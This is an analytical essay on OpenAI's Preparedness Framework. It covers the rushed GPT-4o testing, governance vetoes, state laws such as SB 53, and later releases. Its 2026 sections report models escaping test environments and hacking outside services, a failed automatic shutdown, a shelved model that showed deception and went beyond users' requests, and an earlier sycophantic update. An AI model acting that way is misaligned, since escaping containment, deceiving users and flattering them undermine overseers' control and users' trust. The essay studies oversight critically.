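On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in version 2 of the framework. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent models had by then risen to a medium rating for persuasion. OpenAI would no longer specifically evaluate how persuasive its models were when deciding whether to release them.

OpenAI gave two main reasons. The first was that persuasion did not meet its new criteria for a tracked category. A risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools available in 2021, at least at that scale or cost), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The second was that many of the problems needed "solutions at a systemic or societal level", such as technical standards and laws that help people find out where content came from.

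The company did not say which criteria persuasion failed. The dispute over GPT-4o suggests that the "measurable" criterion was a problem. Persuasion also tends to work gradually, and opponents can answer it, so its harms may be neither immediate nor beyond remedy. Severity is harder to judge. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a manipulated election need not cause either.

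But OpenAI had used almost the same definition of harm in 2023 and had still included persuasion. It described its categories then as "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably foresee. A persuasive model might cause a disaster indirectly, for example by talking an employee into handing over a password. OpenAI kept part of this idea in Version 2 by listing social engineering and deception under two new research categories, which it studies without the full set of release rules. It did not make persuasion itself a research category.

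OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. The headline of Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) described the company as no longer seeing mass manipulation and disinformation "as a critical risk". OpenAI itself made the narrower claim that this framework was the wrong place to deal with persuasion.

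These measures mostly address what people do with a model after its release, whereas a persuasion rating, whatever its faults, was supposed to inform the decision to release it. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the new version, accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but rejects this as an excuse for the higher levels of persuasion, because society could not cope with a model that can convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. It also argues that a company needs to track such risks long before they become problems.

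That objection is strong for the critical level. But a threshold's vagueness is a good reason to define it better, and OpenAI had already found a more workable threshold when it compared o1 with top human writers. While it improved the tests, it could have moved persuasion to the research categories, as it did with nuclear and radiological threats.

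## Whether the framework could have delayed the launch

OpenAI's rules barred it from releasing a model rated high, but the company never officially gave GPT-4o that rating, and the model came out on the planned day. Whether the framework was binding depends on what the word means. "Binding" could mean that a bad test result would have stopped the release, that staff would carry out every step properly even if that took more money or time, or that the launch would wait if the steps took longer than planned.

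A company can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. If it has another version ready, it can refuse to launch a dangerous model without moving the launch date. It can test thoroughly without delaying the launch if testers start early enough. It can also postpone a launch for a month without using the time productively.

### Who could have stopped the release

The governance section of OpenAI's beta framework describes how a test result leads to a decision. The Preparedness team reports its findings to the Safety Advisory Group, which weighs the evidence. The group's chair then forwards the case to the company's leadership, with draft next steps and the reasons for them. The board and the Preparedness team get copies.

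| Who | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness team | Runs the tests, maintains the scorecard, can request an urgent review | Can only recommend |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges the evidence and recommends action | Leadership appoints its members and chair, after consulting the board, and can decide without it |
| Chief executive or a designee | Makes the final decision | The board can overrule it |
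| Board of directors | Receives the documents without having to ask, can reverse a decision or order another course | Has to learn of a problem in time to act |

OpenAI added "for the avoidance of doubt" that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning that it can't hold up a decision by withholding its view. This is sensible, because advisers who could stall a decision by never finishing their review would have a veto that nobody had given them, and the leadership might need to act in an emergency before the advisers had met. But the clause also allows the leadership to launch a model while the advisers are still reading the results.

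The leadership also controls the rating. The chair may propose a change to the scorecard, and the leadership makes the final decision. The ban on releasing a high-risk model is strict, but it applies only once a model has a high rating, which the leadership can decline to approve. A chief executive who wanted to launch a borderline model could therefore do so without breaking the rule, by finding the evidence for a high rating unconvincing.

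OpenAI also said the group should recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while not compromising safety", and should treat a pause in deployment or development as a last resort, though a "potentially necessary" one. This is reasonable general advice, because a safeguard that removes a danger is better than canceling the product. It is less suitable when testing is unfinished, because no safeguard can make up for missing results. The obvious remedy then is to wait, which the framework makes a last resort.

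Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in December 2023 that nobody below the leadership could block a launch. He wanted the Preparedness team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board each to have a veto over risky releases and a "big red button" for emergencies. He compared the lack of a veto below the leadership to the case of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after its launch in 1986. Engineers could advise against that launch but not veto it, and the managers who decided were under political pressure.

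The Challenger comparison fits how the GPT-4o decision was structured better than it fits the facts. The Challenger engineers feared a particular fault, whereas most of the OpenAI staff who complained expected the model to pass. A veto would still have mattered, because a tester could have used it to delay the launch without showing that the model was dangerous. But with four vetoes, any one cautious or obstructive group could have held up every product, and OpenAI's leaders would have had a motive to appoint people who never objected.

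Mowshowitz was pleased that the board had an explicit power to overrule, since its only other option would be to dismiss the chief executive, as it had tried and failed to do with Sam Altman in November 2023. But he asked how to ensure that the board stayed informed and felt able to use this power. In May 2024, the board would have had only days to use it. OpenAI (2025) describes a Safety and Security Committee of the board that oversees major model releases, but the company did not announce the committee until the end of May 2024, about two weeks after the GPT-4o launch.

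### What the warning to the advisers meant

The Preparedness team sensibly warned the Safety Advisory Group that time would be short, which let the advisers clear their schedules. But the warning also meant that OpenAI had set the length of the review, probably at four days or less, before anyone knew what there would be to review.

A short review gives the group time to approve clean results, which can take an afternoon, or to recommend a known safeguard, which takes a little longer. If the advisers doubt a result, having the testers repeat the test or try another method takes days or weeks, and nobody had set that time aside. The group could still have asked for more testing. The leadership would then have had to choose between the request and the launch date, and under the filibuster clause it could have gone ahead without an answer.

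The framework allows hurried reviews so that OpenAI can respond to a danger faster than usual. In the "rare case" that a severe risk develops quickly, the Preparedness team can ask the group to process a report urgently. The GPT-4o review was instead hurried to meet the launch date, which left less time to examine the evidence.

OpenAI wanted safety drills partly because it had foreseen something like this conflict. A useful drill for May 2024 would have had the leadership decide what to do if the launch date was public, a rival was presenting the next day, and the testers wanted another week. The framework was less than five months old at the launch, so OpenAI may not have held its first yearly drill yet. The "dry runs" that the Preparedness representative described to the Post were rehearsals for running the tests quickly, which is almost the opposite of practicing how to respond when testers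 need more time.

The people whom drills are meant to test also have control over them. The advisory group calls for drills, but OpenAI wrote that decisions about drills and audits would follow the standard process, which gives the leadership the final say. Mowshowitz thought such measures would work if the company meant them but would be "easy to ignore if you don't".

### Would a bad result have stopped the release?

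The best evidence that the framework would have delayed the launch is the fallback plan. OpenAI's leaders committed to it before they knew the results, when the commitment was still easy to make but awkward to go back on. The company had also held back the voice feature for safety work, even though this disappointed users. And the rule was public, so a leader who released a model with a high rating would have had to hide the rating or defend it.

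The evidence that the framework could not have delayed the launch, such as the early party invitations, concerns attitudes at OpenAI. This evidence makes it more plausible that a bad test result would have met resistance, but not that OpenAI would have ignored it.

The launch doesn't show whether the framework could have delayed it. If a model passes its tests, a company that would have stopped after a high rating launches on time, and so does a company that would have carried on regardless. An outsider could tell the two companies apart only if a model failed.

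The same point can be put in terms of odds:

new odds that the company would have stopped = old odds × (chance of the evidence if it would have stopped ÷ chance of the evidence if it would not)

Suppose someone starts with even odds. The launch of a passing model is certain for both kinds of company, so it multiplies the odds by one and changes nothing. Now add some invented figures for the rest of the evidence. If 40% of companies that would stop also squeeze their reviews, against 80% of those that wouldn't, the squeezed review halves the odds. If 60% of the companies that would stop agree a fallback plan in advance, against 30% of the others, the plan doubles them again:

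1 × (1 ÷ 1) × (0.4 ÷ 0.8) × (0.6 ÷ 0.3) = 1

The person's view ends up unchanged. Someone who thought a fallback plan was mainly a way to protect the launch date would give it less weight and end up more doubtful that the framework could have delayed the launch. Much of the disagreement about OpenAI depends on guesses like these, and GPT-4o's passing result doesn't show which guess is right.

The closest thing to a failed test was the higher persuasion ratings that came after the launch, which OpenAI blamed on a flawed method. If the method was flawed, the rule never applied. But the rule's greatest weakness, as the episode shows, is that OpenAI decides whether to accept a bad result and also wants to sell the model.

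A dramatic finding, such as GPT-4o reliably guiding novices through making a pathogen, would very probably have stopped the release of that version. It would have been hard to explain away, and too many employees would have known about it. But a borderline finding three days before the event would have left staff no time to check it and advisers little time to discuss it. OpenAI would quite possibly have judged the result unreliable and gone ahead, and it might have been right to do so.

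### Did OpenAI carry out the steps properly, even at a cost?

OpenAI paid evaluators, had its staff work long days on the tests, and ran a large study of the voice feature. A company testing only for appearances would hardly have done all this.

OpenAI was unwilling to allow the calendar time that double-checking and the advisers' review needed. It did not even publish the scorecard until August, though doing so on launch day would have taken almost no effort. The framework had some effect on what OpenAI did, since most of this testing would probably not have taken place in the same form without it, but the effect was weaker where a step conflicted with the launch date.

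### Could the steps move the date?

The record is fairly clear that OpenAI's leaders held to the launch date even when, according to one of Fortune's sources, the testers asked for more time, and that the fallback plan was itself a way to launch on schedule.

OpenAI's defenders can answer that nobody had a strong reason to move the date. Staff expected the model to pass, and it would have been odd to give up an advantage over Google to confirm what nearly everyone believed. On this view the framework wasn't weak in May 2024, because OpenAI had no occasion to use it to delay the launch. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks OpenAI would have launched a dangerous model. It is less convincing here because, if the source is right, the testers did ask for time, and a process that can delay a launch only after testers find a danger can't give them time to look for one.

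The defence also rests on Murati's record of delaying launches for safety teams, which Kahn and colleagues described. That record shows that OpenAI's managers could put safety ahead of a launch date. But GPT-4o was the first major release under the framework, so the earlier delays are better evidence about Murati's judgement and influence than about the framework. When she declined to use her discretion in May, the testers had no written rule to rely on instead.

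The Preparedness team may have had one way to delay the launch, since on a strict reading of the framework OpenAI could not deploy a model without a rating. If the team had refused to propose a rating until it finished testing, the leadership would have had to either wait or overrule it openly. There is no sign that the team considered this, and it may have seen no need, since its representative believed that the week had been enough to complete the tests.

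### What the framework guarantees on paper

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, an academic analysis by six researchers published in September 2025, reached a harsher conclusion about version 2 of the framework. It graded the framework's clauses using affordance theory, which studies what an object lets people do and how strongly it pushes them. A clause may allow, encourage, discourage, request, demand, or refuse an action. Demands and refusals are the strongest grades because nobody can work around them.

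They found that version 2 requests, but does not demand, tests for three kinds of danger (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself). The chief executive appoints the advisory group, decides how much money and staff the evaluations get, and can act without the group. The only clause they graded as a refusal stops the group from filibustering, so in their reading the document protects the leadership's freedom to decide more firmly than anything else.

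Much of this also applies to the beta framework, which has the filibuster clause in nearly the same words, the same power of appointment, and the same preference for the least disruptive measures. But version 2 also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a system with high or critical capabilities, provided that OpenAI announces the change, stays more protective than the rival, and judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise. The beta has no such clause, so OpenAI could not have cited Google's plans to justify lowering its standards in May 2024.

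The analysis uses a very strict standard for what counts as a demand. It describes the framework as materially "nothing more than a PDF file", which is true of any company policy posted online. If a demand is something nobody can work around, no written policy can make one, and the headline result follows almost from the definition. The analysis also says that Altman co-leads the board's safety committee, citing the May 2024 announcement, but he left the committee that September. Its reading of individual clauses is more convincing, and supports Mowshowitz's complaint that the structure gives nobody below the top a veto.

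The researchers list as a limitation that they did not systematically study how the framework interacts with regulation. California enacted a law on that subject on 29 September 2025.

### From promise to legal duty

In May 2024 no statute required OpenAI to have a framework or to follow the one it had. The White House commitments were voluntary, and when the Post asked about them that July, a spokeswoman said President Biden expected the companies to meet them. An employee who thought OpenAI had broken its own rules could complain to a manager or talk to a reporter, but no regulator was responsible for enforcing those rules.

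That has changed in two states. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* rewrote New York's counterpart, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, to resemble the Californian law. The same amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

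| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with a duty to follow their own framework | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Duty | "Write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework | The same, but it must describe the company's methods "in detail" |
| Report on a new model | Due before or at release, with a summary of risk assessments and their results | The same |
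| Maximum penalty for breaking one's own framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for a penalty | The attorney general only | The attorney general only |

Both laws therefore require a company to keep its promises, but neither specifies what those promises must be. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers only to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. A company has to describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities, but the law sets no minimum number of days, tests or reviewers.

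A rushed but completed test would usually be lawful under either act. The attorney general would have a case if a developer promised reviewers five working days in its framework and gave them four, but if it promised only that they would review the results, an hour might be enough. If SB 53 had been in force in May 2024, a prosecutor would have faced the same difficulty as OpenAI's critics, because the beta framework set no time limits.

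This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since they can be fined for breaking any specific promise. They may also change a framework, provided they publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. New York can counter this with its requirement for detail and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, with rules made by its Department of Financial Services, including rules on what else companies should report or publish. A rule requiring developers to disclose how long they had tested each model would not lengthen any test, but it would have settled the dispute over whether testing took one week or nine days.

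The duty to publish a report by launch day would have made the clearest difference to GPT-4o. Instead of its single sentence on 13 May, OpenAI would have had to publish a summary of its assessments, their results and the part outsiders played in them. If some tests were unfinished, as Fortune reported, OpenAI could have waited or published preliminary results labelled as such. It could not have presented those results as final, because both laws forbid materially misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework. Both exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and Held's claim that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" might well qualify.

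SB 53 would also have helped the staff. It protects employees who work on catastrophic safety risks if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If such an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. The law doesn't protect employees for talking to newspapers, as the Post's sources did. The RAISE Act doesn't cover whistleblowers.

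Even so, the laws might not have covered GPT-4o. OpenAI never disclosed how much computing power it used to train the model, so outsiders can't tell whether it crossed the laws' threshold. The only disputed rating was for persuasion, and the laws' definition of catastrophic risk would not include even a chatbot that swung an election by writing good articles. The definition covers expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control.

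The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine equals less than 18 hours of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, the minimum for the full duties to apply. For a larger company, the fine would be trivial compared with the value of launching a day before Google. A public finding that the company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more.

### The first accusation under SB 53

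The first known dispute over the duty to comply arose within weeks and involved OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that February and rated its cybersecurity risk high, the first time it had given a model that rating. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had launched the model without them.

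OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. But it had no definitive test for that ability and relied on indirect measures and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found nothing ambiguous in them. The Midas Project argued that if the text was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

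This disagreement was about safeguards rather than haste, but as in 2024, OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, measured the model against it and concluded that it had complied. Unlike in 2024, a court could disagree with that conclusion. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the case as part of a pattern in which commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with shipping a model. The group is the accuser, so its interpretation calls for some caution. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Nolan he thought the law required little of a company, which only has to adopt a safety plan of its own choosing, be honest about it, and change it when necessary instead of breaking it.

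The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The case is about cybersecurity incidents, so even a victory for the state might not settle how much testing a company must do before a launch.

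## Whether later launches were given more time

Lindsey Held told the Washington Post in July 2024 that OpenAI would allow more time for testing in future, but she did not say how many days or for which launches. The fairest baseline is GPT-4o, whose testers had seven to nine days for the final round. OpenAI kept the promise if the testers of its next major models had more time than that.

Over the next ten months, three releases drew complaints that they were rushed or that warnings were ignored. A testing time was reported for only one of them, in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025).

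| Release | Testing time reported | Source | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, September 2024 | No figure | Kahn and colleagues, mainly from one anonymous source | Two board members called the evaluations rigorous |
| o3, April 2025 | Days, and less than a week for some testers | Financial Times, from eight people | Automated tests can keep up with more frequent releases |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No figure | OpenAI's own account | Releasing it was "the wrong call" |

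### o1 and the funding round

Two months after Held's promise, OpenAI unveiled o1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. Kahn and colleagues reported that some staff thought it too inconsistent and not safe enough to release. Many of the teams under Murati were convinced it was unfinished. The reporters' source said that Altman pushed for a release almost as soon as training ended, and that the company overruled the objections.

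OpenAI reportedly refused to give its staff more time because Altman wanted to show investors that its models were still ahead. The company was trying to raise as much as $7 billion at a valuation of $150 billion. If the account is right, OpenAI had more room to give its staff time than it had in May, when its deadline was Google's conference, because investors could presumably have waited another week or two.

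The post-training team was still refining o1 when Fortune published its article on 1 October, although it normally finishes this work before a launch. This supports the claim of haste without relying on anyone's opinion of the model. But OpenAI had released only a less capable "preview" and a smaller "mini" version, so the team may have been working on the full model that came later.

OpenAI answered through Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency. Both sat on the board committee that oversees safety. They said the release "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations". Unlike the critics, they spoke on the record, and Kolter is well qualified to judge an evaluation. But they did not say how long the tests took or why the company had overruled its staff. They were also partly vouching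 for their own work, since their committee was responsible for catching a bad release.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company kept its promise for o1, because the number of days its testers had isn't public. o1's testers may well have had more time than GPT-4o's.

### Days for o3

The evidence on o3, a later reasoning model, is stronger. Eight people told the Financial Times that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, a short news report from the same day, adds that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts this with GPT-4, which testers had for six months. The sources thought OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

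The article drew on eight people, including staff and outside testers, which is more sources than the Post had for GPT-4o. Several other outlets carried the story, but they summarised the same article and added no new sources.

The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the change. GPT-4's six months seems to be the length of a whole testing programme, while the "days" for o3 could be the time each group had with a nearly finished model. GPT-4o's outside red teaming ran from March to late June, but its final round took about a week. If "days" refers to the last stage, o3 should be compared with that week. In that case, testing time had not fallen from six months to days, though it had not grown either.

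Testers who had less than a week for o3 did not get more time than GPT-4o's testers. OpenAI may have given its own Preparedness team longer, but based on the reported evidence, at least some testers did not get the extra time it had promised.

OpenAI's longest testing period on record was for GPT-4, before the company had a Preparedness Framework, and its shortest came after it had been working under the framework for more than a year. The framework evidently did not prevent the decline in testing time, though it probably didn't cause it either, since competition had increased and OpenAI was releasing models more often.

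### An update that felt "slightly off"

Later that April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually candid account of how the update came to be released.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

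Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, safety tests, hands-on sessions with internal experts, and a trial with a small number of users. The automated scores generally looked good, and users in the trial liked the model. Some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none of them named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the scores and the user trial than to the experts' impressions, and released the model.

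The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Withdrawing a version of GPT-4o was therefore practical, at least when the fault was obvious and an older version was ready.

This case is more about which evidence can stop a launch than about time. Another month of the same automated evaluations would have produced the same good scores, because OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Another week of hands-on testing might have helped testers turn a vague unease into a specific complaint.

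The Preparedness Framework would hardly have helped, because sycophancy was not a tracked category and OpenAI had dropped persuasion, the nearest one, ten days earlier. OpenAI instead promised to change its wider safety review so that problems with deception, reliability or personality would count as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trials looked good. That promise is more useful than Held's because it gives managers a rule to follow when the evidence conflicts.

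### What version 2 changed about timing

OpenAI published version 2 of the framework on 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times article. The company wrote in the new version that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often and with less new training, so it needed evaluations that could keep up with "a faster cadence of model deployment".

| | Beta framework | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
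| Testing during training | As often as needed, including at every doubling of effective compute | At a selected checkpoint, if forecasts suggest the model could pose a severe risk before release |
| Testing before release | Implied for every covered model | Automated evaluations for every covered model |
| Slower tests by people | No fixed trigger | When the Safety Advisory Group asks for them, and periodically to validate the automated ones |
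| Testing after safeguards | Repeat the evaluations on the safeguarded model | Assess how well each safeguard works |
| Safety drills | At least once a year | Lower priority |
| Minimum testing time | None | None |

The automated tests, which OpenAI calls "scalable evaluations", have preset scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level. If a model stays below them, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the dangerous capability and recommend nothing further. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as red teaming by experts, a laboratory study or an outside assessment. A model can therefore complete the process without any slow test, so a short schedule is easier to defend under version 2 than under the beta.

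OpenAI also removed some repeated testing. It dropped the doubling clause, which makes some sense if a small amount of extra training can now produce a large gain. It called re-running capability tests on a safeguarded model "flawed", presumably because testers learn little about what a determined attacker could get from a model that refuses every test question. A model that OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses from one rated below high will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability.

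Some of the changes make the tests more demanding. Testers must use a version of the model that almost never refuses, the most capable settings, and the best software tools available. OpenAI also said it treats any single result as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. Meeting these requirements takes skilled work that automation only partly replaces.

The clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements after a rival releases a risky model applies to safeguards, not testing time. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the release has happened, so an upcoming demonstration, like Google's in May 2024, would not qualify. The clause could still shorten a schedule indirectly by leaving OpenAI fewer safeguards to build and check before a launch.

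### Can a quick automated test be as good?

If automated tests take only hours, testers can run them on the exact version they are about to release, instead of a near-final checkpoint, and repeat them after every change.

How much safety this adds depends on what the company would do otherwise. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company improves a model ten times in a year and that one improvement, equally likely to be any of the ten, makes the model dangerous. A three-month study by experts would catch the danger 95% of the time, but the company has time for only four a year. An automated test would catch it 80% of the time and can cover every improvement.

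| Policy | Chance that the dangerous version reaches users |
|---|---|
| Release all ten separately, study four and leave six untested | 62% |
| Release all ten separately after an automated test | 20% |
| Combine the ten into four releases and study each one | 5% |

Automated testing compares very well with the first policy and poorly with the third. In arguing for scalable evaluations, OpenAI assumes that releases will be frequent. The testers who spoke to the Financial Times in effect questioned that assumption, since a company can also release less often.

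The example also leaves out a weakness of using slow tests mainly as a follow-up. If experts look closely only at models that score high on the automated test, they will miss a dangerous model that scores low. OpenAI can reduce this problem by setting the score thresholds cautiously and by running deep dives on models that score below them. It says it runs deep dives periodically but doesn't specify how often.

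Automated tests also miss whatever nobody thought to measure, as the sycophancy update showed. Similarly, in 2026 OpenAI suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its evaluations had not caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

Shorter testing can be as good as longer testing for known dangers that automated tests measure reliably, such as the ability to solve a set of hacking exercises. It is unlikely to be as good for unfamiliar behaviour or for tests that depend on people. Outside groups benefit least from OpenAI's automation, because it doesn't speed up an assessor who uses a different method and receives the model a few days before launch.

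### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's record looks different starting in the summer of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked four other services and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

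OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the critical level for cybersecurity. The company said the new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

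Smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued during this slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were both slowing or staging some releases, but that neither was stopping.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model escaped a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until it had checked its fixes and tested them against further attacks. It also decided not to resume training the model involved. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, longer than the final round of tests on GPT-4o.

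### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which covered staying within its authorised task and reporting what it had done.

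OpenAI gave up a planned release of this model after it fell short in testing, whereas GPT-4o had passed its tests. The decision is the best evidence that a bad test result can stop an OpenAI launch.

But the decision was easier than it would have been in 2024. OpenAI had begun selling the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, only weeks before, so it had a new model to offer. Customers were unlikely to miss an upgrade that had become less honest about its own work. OpenAI would face a harder test if the new model were much more capable and a rival's launch were due the next day.

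It is also doubtful that the Preparedness Framework stopped the release. Deception is not a tracked category in version 2, where it matters mainly as evidence about safeguards, since a model with dangerous capabilities needs protection against its own misbehaviour as well as against misuse. In its reported explanation, OpenAI cited a safety bar but not a risk level. The decision fits better with OpenAI's promise after the sycophancy episode to treat deception as a reason to block a launch.

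### Reviews before each stage

OpenAI has since added earlier checks. For Astra, it introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model behaves as intended, before more staff could use the model. OpenAI wrote that confidence in safety must "increasingly set the pace" of progress. That is more modest than its 2024 claim to Fortune that only safety and readiness determined its release dates.

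OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, proposes requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. OpenAI called the full standard "aspirational" for AI and said it was still working on a framework.

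By November, OpenAI had described a three-stage process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research, the company trains models without live internet access. When staff begin using the models, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. Before public release, it adds protection against large-scale misuse. A model needs a review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

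Reviewing a model at three stages should leave less to discover in the last week before launch. In May 2024, the Preparedness team was still waiting for a final model after OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party. A team that reviews a model before staff start using it has a much longer record to work from and can object before anyone plans the launch event.

Outside assessors may benefit too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure on-site environment. Apollo and METR assessed GPT-4o only after its release. Being on site should make it harder for OpenAI to hand them a model at the last minute, though it doesn't guarantee them a set number of days with each one.

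### Did the framework or the incidents change the schedule?

Astra is the strongest evidence that the framework slowed OpenAI's work. Under version 2, OpenAI must add safeguards during development once it expects a model to reach the critical level, and must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the critical standard. On 7 August, it determined that Astra might have reached that level for cybersecurity, one of the framework's tracked categories. It then required its strictest security for work on the model and kept many tasks paused until they met those requirements.

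OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, and by 8 September OpenAI had begun releasing the model, about a month after the first warning. The release is consistent with version 2, which allows OpenAI to release a dangerous model with sufficient safeguards, but the framework's highest rating delayed Astra by weeks at most, if at all.

The incidents did more to prompt the training pauses. OpenAI stopped some work on its research systems immediately after the Hugging Face breach. Fortune linked the August pause to that breach, and linked the later security restrictions to the evidence about Astra's abilities. The escape is the only known trigger for the September pause. OpenAI wrote in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". In version 2, it had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the critical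 level, but it had not yet done so when Astra approached that level.

Bad publicity explains the individual decisions less convincingly. The September pause began on the day of the escape, several days before OpenAI announced it. OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before the Wall Street Journal reported the decision, though it confirmed this only afterwards. Still, the Hugging Face breach had led to a Senate investigation, and California law now required developers to follow their own frameworks, so another failure would have harmed OpenAI far more in September 2026 than in May 2024.

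The September escape also shows that OpenAI's practice can differ from its written rules. In August OpenAI had said that if staff could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert, they were expected to pause the activity. Five weeks later, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes of the escape, and a person acknowledged it three minutes after that. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI now says it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It has not published a minimum time that testers will get before a launch.

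## Lawsuits that cite the compressed testing

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT running GPT-4o. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August. They argue in part that OpenAI released GPT-4o without proper testing, and their main evidence is the week of compressed testing in May 2024. The employees who first complained about that week were worried about tests for catastrophic risk, while the Raines use it to explain harm to one vulnerable user.

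### What the families allege

According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the Raines' original complaint alleged that Altman had moved up the launch to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible". Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in the year but compressed months of planned evaluation into one week. It also alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff when they demanded more time for red teaming.

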